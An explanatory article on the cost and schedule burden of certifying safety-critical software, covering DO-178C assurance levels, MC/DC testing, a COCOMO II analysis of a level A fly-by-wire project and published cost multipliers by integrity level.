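# Cost and schedule burden of developing certified safety-critical software

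## Safety-critical software and how it is certified

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, sets railway signals, fires airbags and shuts down chemical plants when the pressure gets too high. The companies that build it must write programs that work and produce documented evidence that those programs are safe enough to use. Engineers call the second task assurance, meaning the activities and evidence that justify confidence in a system's safety. Certification comes at the end, when an authority or an accredited assessor formally approves the product as meeting the applicable safety requirements.

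The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes the cost of projects that deliver highly dependable software as "often exorbitant". It also reports that developers of such systems do far more reviews, documentation and testing than commercial developers, though with much the same underlying methods. Much of the extra money therefore pays for more of the ordinary work of software engineering. The developer pays first, because regulators expect whoever applies for approval to produce the evidence that the software is safe. The cost then raises the price of aircraft, trains and cars. People also lose out when a company drops a useful product because approval would cost too much.

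### How software gets its integrity level

Safety standards sort software into integrity levels, which set the degree of rigour according to how severe the consequences of failure would be. In civil aviation the main document is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. It is published by RTCA, a US non-profit that brings industry and regulators together to write aviation guidance. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The levels in DO-178C, called design assurance levels (DALs), run from A, the strictest, to E.

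The software's level is chosen before anyone applies DO-178C. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning implicit in DO-178C and found that it rests on a separate safety assessment of the aircraft. In that assessment, engineers list the functions of the aircraft's systems, work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and assign the result to one of five classes. A catastrophic failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous failure would cut safety margins sharply or cause serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board. A major failure would cut margins significantly or significantly increase the crew's workload. A minor failure would cause a nuisance that the crew can easily handle, such as a routine change of flight plan, and a failure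 in the fifth class would have no effect on safety. The software is then given the level that matches the worst failure it could contribute to.

The level assigned to aircraft software depends on the consequences of its failure, not on how difficult it is to program. If the computer that turns the pilots' control movements into commands for the elevators and ailerons fails, the crew may lose the aircraft. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives level A as the typical classification for flight control software. The cabin entertainment system on the same airliner may well be a larger program, but *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) lists passenger entertainment among the systems that evaluators treat as level E, where DO-178C has no objectives to meet.

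Other industries have their own scales. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry and uses safety integrity levels (SILs), while ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs).

| Standard | Field | Levels, mildest to strictest | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Civil aircraft | DAL E, D, C, B, A | Worst effect of a failure on the aircraft, crew and passengers |
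| IEC 61508 | Industrial plant and machinery | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much risk the safety function has to remove |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity of the harm, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver can control it |

These scales have no official equivalence. Even the letters run in opposite directions, since A is the strictest level in an aircraft and the mildest in a car. In *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems*, Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder (2021) looked for common ground between the standards on behalf of Siemens. They found that each industry sets a different threshold for acceptable risk because each defines severity and likelihood differently. Aviation and rail engineers also assign a level first to a function of the system, whereas car engineers assign it first to a safety goal.

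The strictest levels share some techniques, including modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A, and the other two standards highly recommend it at SIL 4 and ASIL D. However, no standard supports treating cost figures for ASIL D software as equivalent to those for level A software.

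### Counting objectives

DO-178C sets out its requirements as objectives, each of which the developer must satisfy and show evidence for. One objective, for example, is that the software's high-level requirements trace back to the requirements of the aircraft system. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European regulator EASA, states that an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools to avionics developers, publishes the following counts of objectives.

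| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who checks an item must be someone other than the person who wrote it. The totals are standard, except that some published tables give 24 for level D. The figures in the last column vary more between sources, and another widely copied version gives 30, 18, 5 and 2.

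Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, from C to B seven, and from B to A two. The large increase at level C comes where developers have to start showing evidence about the inside of the program. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the case for level D software rests on its high-level requirements and the finished program, while the case for level C also covers the detailed requirements and architecture in between. The two objectives that apply only at level A are MC/DC and a check of any machine code added by the compiler that nobody can trace to the source code.

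The number of objectives is probably a poor guide to a project's cost. If cost were proportional to that number, a level A project would cost about 15 per cent more than a level C project and 2.7 times as much as a level D project. But objectives differ greatly in size, since a planning document may satisfy one and a long test campaign another. *Beyond Tradition* (2023), a study of agile methods in aerospace, notes a caution in DO-178C that its tables are not checklists and do not cover everything that compliance involves. The number of objectives that need an independent checker also rises from 8 at level C to 21 at level B and 33 at level A, which means more people and more handovers, even though the total number of objectives rises little. Only measurements of effort can settle the question, and the published ones have problems too.

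Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, reports that the committee behind DO-178C was instructed to consider the economic impact of its changes without compromising safety. Its members started from the view that the 1992 version, DO-178B, already struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and they meant to update it "without raising the bar". Pothon is a consultant, and his contributors included staff of Airbus and of the tool vendor AdaCore, so this judgement of the right balance is largely the industry's own.

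### Who checks the evidence

The FAA and EASA accept DO-178C as one way to comply with their airworthiness rules. An applicant may propose another, but in practice few have much room to do so. The National Research Council's committee noted that developers could not use a different approach to structural coverage, the measurement of how much of the code the tests exercise, without considerable negotiation. Applicants have more freedom over how they meet an objective than over whether they meet it. They may choose their own development process and substitute other activities for those in the guidance, provided the authority agrees.

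Regulators evaluate avionics as part of the whole aircraft. The vendor generates the evidence and evaluators check it, but the FAA does not have enough engineers to place one in every project. It therefore delegates much of the oversight to designated engineering representatives, who are engineers employed by independent firms or by the manufacturers. This arrangement drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The representatives typically review a project four times. They look first at the plans, then at the requirements, design and code when about half of each is ready, then at the testing when it is about half done, and finally at the complete package. The FAA keeps the final sign-off. The early reviews exist largely to save money, because fixing a flaw in the process costs less when half the code exists than when all of it does.

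As Zeller and colleagues point out, rail and aerospace developers need an assessment of conformity to the standard as well as their own safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe, and in rail an independent assessor usually carries out this assessment. Carmakers arrange their own ISO 26262 assessments, with reviewers from another department or an outside firm.

Evaluators do not always agree, and their disagreements also add to costs. The National Research Council's committee found that the results of DO-178B evaluations varied widely between evaluators. One might accept a checklist where another would document numerous deficiencies from personal experience, and the standard's text was not clear enough to settle who was right. In a survey it cited, 76 per cent of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. Regulators later added guidance and training,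 which improved consistency and also made the process more prescriptive.

### Why the evidence concerns the process

The failure rates that regulators want make it difficult to certify software only by testing the finished product. Rapita Systems lists targets of one in a billion or less for level A, one in ten million for level B and one in a hundred thousand for level C. By convention, these are rates per flight hour for the aircraft system in which the software runs.

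If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, testers must run the system without a failure until that chance drops to 5 per cent, when T is about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running day and night would need about 340 years, and strictly speaking any change to the code would mean starting again. The rigs would also have to reproduce real flight conditions, including rare ones.

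The National Research Council's committee described testing as usually insufficient to establish high dependability. Certification therefore also relies on evidence about how the developers worked. According to *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014), evaluators judge the software by properties of the process that produced it. Holloway and Graydon split the evidence into a main argument about the product and a confidence argument. At level D, the main argument is that the high-level requirements correctly refine those of the aircraft system and that the finished program satisfies them. The confidence argument covers planning, the checking of verification results, configuration management (control over versions and changes), quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. Even at level D, the evidence for planning alone comes from five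 documents.

Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasoning that would show why good process evidence implies safe software, and often could not find it. In many places, neither DO-178C nor its companion volume explains why satisfying a given set of objectives is enough, so they could only assert that it was.

Certified avionics software has a good service record, but there is less evidence that every required step contributes to it. The National Research Council's committee found that the avionics process was highly regarded and that software had played a part in only a handful of incidents. It added that this does not show that each prescribed step is necessary or worth its cost, and cited a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney that compared software certified at levels A and B. The study found no discernible difference in the remaining anomalies, many of which were serious and safety-related.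 The committee inferred that MC/DC, the main difference between the two levels, did little to expose the serious defects still in the code. This single study covered older software and counted flaws rather than accidents, but it suggests that moving from level B to level A may improve safety less than the added cost implies.

Security certification has a worse history. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, at the highest level that commercial vendors usually seek. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after release. Windows Server 2003, its successor, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before it had undergone any such evaluation, which Microsoft attributed to better methods for catching coding errors. One member of the Council's committee took part in that comparison at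 Microsoft, so it is not fully independent. It does show that a company can spend heavily on evidence that has little bearing on how secure its software is.

### What counts as cost

The most visible cost is engineering effort, the hours people spend on reviews, tests, documents and traceability (the recorded links from each requirement to its design, code and tests). Analysts usually express it as a cost multiplier, the effort of developing software at a given integrity level divided by the effort for a stated baseline. The baseline matters as much as the ratio, because comparing with level D software gives a very different multiplier from comparing with an ordinary office application.

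Delay adds a separate cost, because a late aircraft earns nothing while its maker still pays for the factory and staff. The causes of delay are also harder to separate. Of 16 major FAA projects to modernize US air traffic systems that government auditors were tracking in May 2005, nine were between 2 and 12 years late and 11 were over budget, with total cost growth above $5.6 billion. Software was the main reason given, but that includes both the difficulty of writing the software and the work of showing that it is safe.

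Approval also makes later changes expensive. A company that alters a certified product has to renew the approval and the evidence behind it, a process called recertification. A small correction to the code can require a lot of work on the related tests and documents.

The hardest burden to measure is the loss of products that are never built. The Council's committee warned that without better methods, some systems people want may be impossible to build, and that society may refuse to field a beneficial system if nobody can show convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is low enough. In the United States, the threat of litigation also discourages deployment, because a company is more likely to face a damages claim for deploying a system that injures someone than for not deploying one that would have prevented injuries.

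## Where the extra effort goes

Most of the engineering effort that assurance adds goes into the documents, reviews and tests for each piece of code. An invented requirement for an airliner's ground spoilers shows how they build up. These panels rise from the wings after touchdown to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If software raised them in flight, the crew might lose the aircraft, so in this example the safety assessment has put the software at level A. The aircraft's designers want the spoilers to rise when the crew has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. The software can detect that the aircraft is on the ground from weight on the main wheels or from wheel speed.

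### From a requirement to tested code

The software team first writes a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do but not how. It has an identifier, a version number and a named author. A reviewer then uses a written checklist to check that the requirement agrees with the aircraft designers' request and with the other requirements, that the flight computer can meet it, and that it can be tested. At level A, someone other than the author must make the most important checks. In ordinary commercial development, the same requirement would probably be a sentence in a task list, and the programmer who picked it up would interpret it alone.

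The team then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without asking questions. They cover which sensor signals to read, how long a wheel must spin before the reading counts, and what to do when two sensors disagree. Some don't trace to any high-level requirement. For example, a rule to ignore signals shorter than 50 milliseconds comes from how switches behave, not from what the aircraft's designers wanted. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the team must pass them back to the safety engineers in case they introduce unintended behaviour.

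Commercial teams usually treat the code as the detailed description of the software and don't write a separate one. Certified projects sometimes write theirs late. In a survey for an FAA-commissioned study, 68 per cent of respondents had used some form of reverse engineering on a project, reconstructing requirements or other documents from existing code. The guidance allowed this, but the FAA was concerned that such documents would just restate the code.

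The code for the spoiler decision may run to twenty lines. Commercial teams review code too, so the difference here is smaller, but the level A reviewer compares each line with a written requirement and signs a record of the comparison. Careful reading seems to find most faults. In the same FAA study, engineers on 13 projects with about 250,000 lines of code found 77 per cent of the reported problems by inspection and reasoning, and the rest through testing and coverage measurement. The project records came from Verocel, which sells verification services.

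Testing then starts again from the requirements. The testers write cases for normal operation and for abnormal inputs, such as a dead wheel-speed sensor, and take the expected results from the requirements. Other engineers review the test cases, procedures and results. Many commercial programmers write tests by reading the code, but certification guidance does not accept such tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains that they cannot reveal a requirement the programmer forgot, and that the person writing them tends to take whatever the code does as correct.

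### Counting the tests for one decision

Once the requirement-based tests have run, the team measures structural coverage. Level C software needs tests that execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and level A adds MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false item, and a decision is the whole expression that combines them. The spoiler decision has three conditions:

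deploy if A and (B or C)

Here A means the crew has armed the spoilers, B means there is weight on the wheels, and C means the wheels are spinning fast enough.

One test in which the spoilers deploy executes every statement, and adding a second in which they stay down satisfies the level B coverage requirement. Suppose all three conditions are true in the first test and only A is false in the second, so both ground signals are present each time. If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or" between the ground signals, both tests still pass. The spoilers would then fail to deploy when an aircraft touched down with only one of the signals present, for example with its wheels spinning but too little weight on them.

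MC/DC would catch this mistake. For each condition, the testers need two cases that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes.

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of A, tests 1 and 3 the effect of B, and tests 3 and 4 the effect of C. The mistyped program fails test 1 because it waits for both signals. Four tests are therefore enough, compared with eight to try every combination. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for all combinations. With 36 conditions, that is 37 tests for MC/DC and about 69 billion for all combinations, which would take almost 22 years on a rig that ran 100 tests a second. The number of conditions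 also depends on how the programmer writes the decision. The equivalent expression (A and B) or (A and C) has four conditions, because A counts each time it appears.

Decisions with many conditions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five level A avionics units from two aircraft models in 1995. Of about 20,250 expressions, 81 per cent had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond the level B criterion. Ninety-six per cent had three or fewer, and only 42 expressions had more than 15. If each expression had its own set of tests, the minimum number of tests would rise by a fifth, from about 40,500 at level B to roughly 48,600 at level A. This is a rough calculation from grouped counts, and in practice one test exercises many decisions.

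Developers nevertheless regard the requirement as expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report from an industry survey that many consider it difficult and its cost exorbitant, and they suspect that scarce information explains some of the difficulty. The count of tests leaves out the work of dealing with gaps. When the coverage tool shows that no test has exercised a condition, the engineer may not simply invent an input that reaches it, since the tests have to come from requirements. The engineer has to find out why the gap exists:

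- If a test is missing, someone writes, reviews and runs it.
- If a requirement is missing, the work starts again at the top of the chain.
- If no requirement calls for the code, the programmer removes it and the testers repeat the affected tests.
- If the code is there for use on the ground, such as a maintenance routine, the team must show that it cannot run by accident in flight.

The team must also check how components pass data and control to one another and, at level A, any machine code from the compiler that cannot be traced to the source code. A commercial team that measures coverage can set its own target, such as 80 per cent of statements, and need not explain why the rest went untested.

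Experts disagree about whether the last step is worth its cost. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson report critics' argument that MC/DC is unrelated to software safety and finds no errors that functional testing would miss. The National Research Council's committee drew a similar conclusion from the comparison of level A and level B software. Hayhurst and colleagues answer that requirement-based tests alone cannot show that a program is free of unintended functions. On that view, coverage analysis is worth its cost partly because it exposes code that should not be there, which a count of test failures would not record.

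### Links, versions and independent checks

If the spoiler requirement breaks down into four low-level requirements, each needing one normal and one abnormal test case, then 20 lines of code require 14 controlled items: one high-level requirement, four low-level requirements, one source file and eight test cases. Traceability adds at least 17 links: one from the high-level requirement to its source in the aircraft's requirements, four from the low-level requirements to the high-level one, four from the code to the low-level requirements, and eight from the test cases to the requirements they verify. Most of the items also have a review record, and the tests add procedures and results.

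Links between requirements and code let an engineer search in both directions. A requirement with no code means somebody forgot a function, and code with no requirement may do something nobody asked for. In ordinary development, people keep much of this information in their heads or search for it when something breaks.

Configuration control covers requirements, tests and results as well as source code. The team must be able to state which version of each belongs to the released program, and to rebuild that program with the same compiler. When somebody finds a fault, the team records it in a problem report and tracks the correction through every affected item. Commercial teams routinely keep source code under version control, but few do the same for signed checklists and test results.

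Many of these steps require independence, meaning that a second person checks the author's work. The reviewer has to understand spoiler logic well enough to notice a mistake, so the project pays for that knowledge twice, and the author often waits for an answer. A tool can sometimes replace the second person if the team has qualified it by showing the authority that it can be trusted for that purpose. Commercial teams also review code, but they seldom have a second person check requirements, test cases or test results.

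Quality assurance staff check whether people followed the plans and have the authority to insist on corrections. The regulator's representatives also conduct four reviews. An ordinary project has no equivalent of either unless a customer asks for one.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow with the program

Some of this work hardly depends on the size of the program. Before writing requirements, the team must prepare a plan for the certification authority and plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. It also needs written standards for requirements, design and code, and must set up its tools and qualify some of them. A company on its first project must also learn how to do all this and correct its early mistakes.

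Some of the extra effort, such as planning, setting up tools and initial training, depends little on the program's size. The rest grows with the program, because every further requirement brings its own reviews, tests, traceability links and records. Small certified programs are therefore expensive per line of code. If the plans, tools and initial training took 60 person-months, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would add 1.8 hours per line to a 5,000-line sensor program and about three minutes per line to a 170,000-line flight control system.

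Productivity usually falls as software projects grow, because more people have to communicate and more parts have to fit together. Small projects can become more productive as they grow, and the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which describes a widely used method of estimating software effort, gives fixed start-up costs, such as adapting tools and setting up standards, as one reason.

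The manual also treats learning as a percentage of the work rather than a fixed amount of effort. A team with at most two months' experience of similar applications needs 22 per cent more effort than an average team, and one with six years' experience needs 19 per cent less. On these figures, the less experienced team needs about 1.5 times the effort of the more experienced one, whatever the size of the program. Learning on a first project therefore probably adds both a fixed amount of effort and some extra effort for every line of code.

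### How COCOMO II estimates effort

Barry Boehm and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) fitted COCOMO II, short for Constructive Cost Model, to records of 161 projects. Its main formula is:

PM = A × Size^E × (EM₁ × EM₂ × … × EM₁₆)

E = B + 0.01 × (SF₁ + SF₂ + … + SF₅)

PM is the effort in person-months of 152 hours, and Size is thousands of source lines of code. The constants A = 2.94 and B = 0.91 come from the fit. Each effort multiplier, EM, represents one characteristic of the product, computer, staff or project. Its value is 1.00 for an average rating, higher for a rating that makes the work harder and lower for a favourable one. The five scale factors, SF, describe the project as a whole and are part of the exponent E, so they matter more as the program grows. When E is greater than 1, doubling the size more than doubles the effort.

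A second formula gives the schedule in months:

TDEV = C × PM^F, where F = D + 0.2 × (E − B)

In the COCOMO II manual's schedule equation, the constant C is 3.67 and D is 0.28. If managers want the software sooner than the equation predicts, a seventeenth multiplier raises the estimated effort. Asking for delivery in 85 per cent of the normal time adds 14 per cent to the effort.

### A fly-by-wire project with published figures

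Few companies publish what a certified program cost them. *Safety Critical Software Effort Estimation using COCOMO II* (Pereira dos Santos and Goncalves Vieira Ferreira, 2018) compares estimated with actual effort on an aeronautical project that followed DO-178C. The two researchers' fuller 2019 account of a level A project includes every rating, the hours worked and the staffing. The software was for a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. Work ran from June 2013 to December 2017. The developer, a Brazilian company with about 200 software engineers given the pseudonym Harpia, wrote the control laws, the test functions and the handling of failures. A US supplier provided the software closest to the hardware.

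At the planning stage Harpia's engineers expected 140,000 lines, judging from similar projects. They then rated the five scale factors:

- Experience of similar work was average (3.72), because the company had built one comparable system and had done years of research.
- Flexibility received the worst rating (5.07), because of certification, a tight deadline and fixed interfaces with the supplier.
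- Control of risk was average (4.24).
- Team cohesion also received the worst rating (5.48), since many of the staff were new and the work was split between two countries.
- Process maturity was very good (1.56).

These add up to 20.07, so E is 0.91 + 0.2007, or 1.1107. Six of the sixteen effort multipliers were average. The other ten were as follows.

| Factor | Harpia's reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
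| Required reliability | Flight control software | 1.26 |
| Product complexity | Very complex, but without distributed processing | 1.34 |
| Documentation | Documents that DO-178C demands at level A | 1.23 |
| Execution time limit | At most 70 per cent of processor capacity | 1.11 |
| Analyst capability | Team still in training | 1.19 |
| Programmer capability | All had earlier programming experience | 0.76 |
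| Staff continuity | Under 3 per cent turnover a year | 0.81 |
| Application experience | Several new recruits | 1.10 |
| Software tools | Qualified tools, including a code generator | 0.78 |
| Work at several sites | Two Brazilian states and the United States | 1.22 |

The product of the effort multipliers is 1.767, which gives 2.94 × 140^1.1107 × 1.767 = 1,257 person-months. The schedule formula gives 36 months. Harpia planned for 85 per cent of that, or 30.6 months.

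The project met all DO-178C objectives, but it took 270,560 hours, or 1,780 person-months, over 54 months. The program had grown to about 170,000 lines. Putting the final size into the formula, with every other rating unchanged and no schedule compression, separates the effect of this growth from the rest of the overrun.

| | Harpia's estimate | Formula with the final size | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
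| Lines of code | 140,000 | 170,000 | about 170,000 |
| Person-months | 1,257 | 1,560 | 1,780 |
| Months | 30.6 | 38.6 | 54 |
| Average staff | 41 | 40 | 33 |
| Hours per line | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.59 |

Growth in size accounts for about 300 of the 523 extra person-months, leaving about 220 unexplained. The researchers suggest that COCOMO II misses the reviews, coverage analysis and independent checks that DO-178C requires. That may be part of the answer, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model covers less of the project than Harpia's hours, which run from conception to certification. The USC Center for Software Engineering states that the model's estimates start once the requirements are agreed and end when the software passes its acceptance review. Planning and requirements typically add 7 per cent to the effort, and moving the software into use adds another 12 per cent. Adding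 the first allowance to the corrected estimate gives about 1,670 person-months and adding both gives about 1,860, so the actual figure lies between them.

The same correction removes most of the apparent delay. For a program of this size, planning and requirements add roughly 22 per cent to the schedule and the final transition adds 12.5 per cent, which extends the 38.6 months to about 52, close to the 54 that Harpia needed. The manual describes these allowances as provisional, and certification corresponds only loosely to its transition phase. Even so, the gap between 30.6 and 54 months reflects an optimistic plan more than the burden of DO-178C. Harpia also shortened its schedule without adding the 14 per cent of effort that the model adds for such compression, which would have raised its original estimate to 1,433 person-months.

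The 40 per cent error reported in the 2019 account also does not match its own definition, which is the difference between actual and estimated effort divided by actual effort. The difference was 523 and the actual effort was 1,780, which gives 29 per cent. Dividing by the estimate instead gives 42 per cent. The 2018 paper reports 31 per cent, which is closer to the result under the stated definition.

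Harpia's project team grew from 7 people during planning to 12 for requirements, 40 for design, 45 for coding, 50 for integration and 55 for verification, although the account elsewhere gives the peak as 48. Of the 71 objectives at level A, 43 concern verification. COCOMO II's standard breakdown for a large project puts about half the effort into detailed design, coding and unit tests and less than a third into the integration and testing that follow, whereas Harpia's team was still growing when it reached verification. The account gives the number of people in each phase but not the hours spent on each activity, so it can't be used to calculate verification's share of the cost.

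### What the model attributes to assurance

The ratings allow a rough estimate of how much the model adds for assurance. The reliability multiplier is 1.26, the value for software whose failure would risk human life, and the documentation multiplier is 1.23, which together give 1.55. The poor flexibility rating adds a little more. An average rating of 3.04 instead of 5.07 would have lowered the exponent by 0.0203, and 140^0.0203 is 1.11. The combined factor is about 1.7. By this estimate, about 520 of the 1,257 estimated person-months were for assurance, although the flexibility rating also reflected the deadline and the outside supplier.

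The factor of 1.7 compares Harpia's project with COCOMO II's average project, which already includes a good deal of assurance. By the model's definitions, the average project's unit tests cover every statement and branch, its engineers check that the design traces to the requirements, and about 6 per cent of its effort goes to configuration management and quality assurance. The model's sponsors included Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, the FAA and several parts of the US military, so the projects it was based on were probably not lightweight. The same calculation gives a factor of about 3.0 against a program at the bottom of all three scales, whose failure would be a slight inconvenience and whose documentation leaves many needs uncovered.

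Flight control software also takes more effort than office software because the problem is harder. Harpia's multipliers for complexity and processor limits together come to 1.49, nearly as much as those for reliability and documentation. Much of that extra effort would be needed even if the software didn't have to be certified.

All these figures depend on ratings that Harpia's own engineers chose, and small changes to those ratings change the result a lot. Rating the programmers "high" instead of "very high" would have added about 200 person-months to the estimate, nearly as much as the unexplained part of the overrun. The good ratings for programmers, staff continuity and tools together cut the estimate by more than half. The manual recommends calibrating the model to an organization's own past projects, which Harpia did not do.

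The actual figure of 1.6 hours a line is uncertain too. Harpia's estimate covered the supplier's software as well as its own, but it is unclear whether the published hours include the supplier's staff. It is also unclear how Harpia counted generated code. COCOMO II counts the instructions given to a code generator, not the lines it produces, and counting the output would lower the apparent hours per line.

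There is also no version of Harpia's software built without DO-178C to compare it with. The 1,780 person-months cover the whole project, so the share spent on assurance has to be estimated with COCOMO II. That model is too coarse to estimate the effort for each level. The highest rating on its reliability scale is "risk to human life", which fits level B software as well as level A, since a hazardous failure can also kill.

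## Measured cost multipliers by integrity level

COCOMO II does not distinguish between certified levels, so the cost of a level A program relative to a level D one has to come from figures that companies and consultants have published. These figures vary widely, from 15 per cent above ordinary good practice for level D in aviation to more than ten times the effort for ASIL D in cars. Much of the difference depends on what each author treated as normal development.

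### Lines of code a day at levels A to D

The most detailed figures come from a 2009 study by Rockwell Collins, a US avionics manufacturer, for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. The company was estimating the cost of certifying new aircraft radios under DO-178B and DO-254, the equivalent guidance for electronic hardware. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, reported the study's chart of source lines of code (SLOC) produced per developer per day, which is described there as industry experience. The hours below assume an eight-hour day.

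| Level | Lines a day | Hours a line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 0.67–2.67 |
| B | 8–20 | 0.40–1.00 |
| C | 15–40 | 0.20–0.53 |
| D | 25–64 | 0.13–0.32 |

At these rates, a 100,000-line program would need 440 to 1,750 person-months at level A and 80 to 210 at level D. Level A takes 5.3 times as much work per line as level D if both teams work at the fast end of their ranges, and 8.3 times as much if both work at the slow end. If one team is fast and the other slow, the ratio could be as low as 2 or as high as 21.

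Harpia's fly-by-wire project took about 1.6 hours per line of code, or five lines a day. That is within the level A range, but the range is so wide that the agreement provides only weak support.

The ratio of 5 to 8 also reflects the difficulty of level A software such as flight control. If level A software were harder than level D software by Harpia's complexity multiplier of 1.34, adjusting for that difference would lower the ratio to between 4 and 6. The origin of the study's figures is unclear, and Rockwell Collins makes certified radios, so it had a commercial interest in how expensive those radios looked.

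### Multipliers over uncertified software

Rates at levels A to D do not measure how much more certified software costs than uncertified software. The usual baseline is a grade on the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) or its successor, CMMI. Both rate how disciplined an organisation's development process is, from 1 (largely improvised) to 5 (continuously improving). At level 2 managers plan and track each project, and at level 3 the whole organisation follows a defined process.

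Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* compares the cost of each level with that of good financial or consumer software from a team between CMMI levels 2 and 3. He puts level D 15 per cent above that baseline, because most of what it requires is normal engineering, and level C 35 per cent above level D. He argues that level B adds much less than the 50 to 70 per cent people might expect, because tests written from detailed requirements already exercise 80 to 90 per cent or more of the branches in the code, leaving few extra tests to write. He calls the step from B to A "quite minor", since the hundredfold improvement in reliability has to come from duplicated hardware.

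Hilderman estimates that DO-178C adds 25 to 40 per cent overall to the initial cost of software engineering, but his own figures for individual levels exceed that range above level D. A 15 per cent increase followed by a 35 per cent increase gives a multiplier of 1.55 at level C. He bases the figures on consulting work, including reviews of clients' existing processes that take two to four weeks each. His firm, AFuzion, sells training, checklists and consulting to companies that must comply with DO-178C, and a modest estimate may persuade more of them to enter the market.

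Rockwell Collins thought Hilderman's estimate was too low. It put level D at 2.0 to 2.9 times the effort of a team at CMMI level 2 or 3, then added 54 per cent for level C and a further 43 per cent for level B, which brings level B to 4.4–6.4 times the baseline. *What is the Development Effort?*, from Solcept, a Swiss company that sells safety-critical development, summarises the relevant pages of the Eurocontrol study.

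The range of 2.0 to 2.9 appears to be an adjustment of Hilderman's estimate, not a separate measurement. Rockwell Collins cited his estimate of a 25 to 40 per cent increase and judged that the true figure was 75 to 150 percentage points higher. Adding the two ranges gives an increase of 100 to 190 per cent, which is a multiplier of 2.0 to 2.9. Solcept could not identify where the study's "industry averages" came from.

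Solcept also quotes multipliers from an article about the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. Compared with a system that simply works, the article suggests 1.5 to 3 times the effort at ASIL A, 2 to 4 at ASIL B, 5 to 8 at ASIL C and 10 or more at ASIL D. It says planners "could" consider these values, which reads more like advice than a report of finished projects. Solcept thinks the baseline probably already includes some process discipline, so it doubles the figures to compare them with improvised development. Its doubled range for ASIL C and D wrongly starts at 5 instead of 10.

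Solcept used its own judgement to derive easy-to-remember factors from these sources. Improvised development counts as 1, structured development with requirements and reviews as 3, levels D and C as 5, and levels B and A as 7. For a very rough first estimate, Solcept suggests one hour per line. Rockwell Collins's figures, adjusted to the same baseline, would put level B at 11 to 16, but Solcept thinks those steps are probably too high.

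Some sources report cost in dollars instead of hours. Solcept cites a claim by Coverity, a vendor of code-analysis tools, that DO-178 certification typically costs $25 to $100 a line. Koopman's *Embedded Software Costs $15-$40 per line of code* (2010) covers ordinary software in industrial and transport equipment, and he raised the estimate to $25 to $50 in 2015. His figures include testers, managers, tools and meetings, but not support after release.

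Coverity's figure could cover either the whole development or only the certification work on top of ordinary development. If it covers the whole development, certified software costs about 1.7 to 2.5 times as much as the software in Koopman's 2010 range. If it covers only certification, the multiplier is 2.7 to 3.5. Coverity sells tools that it says reduce certification costs, so it has reason to quote high ones.

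### Whether the cost follows the number of objectives

If cost followed the number of DO-178C objectives, most of the increase above level D would come at level C, where the count rises from 26 to 62. The table shows the factor by which the number of objectives and the cost figures change from each level to the next, so a value of 2 means doubling.

| Step | All objectives | Objectives with independence | Rockwell Collins, lines a day | Rockwell Collins, percentages | Hilderman |
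|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| C to B | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.9–2.0 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| B to A | 1.03 | 1.6 | 1.7–2.7 | no figure | "quite minor" |

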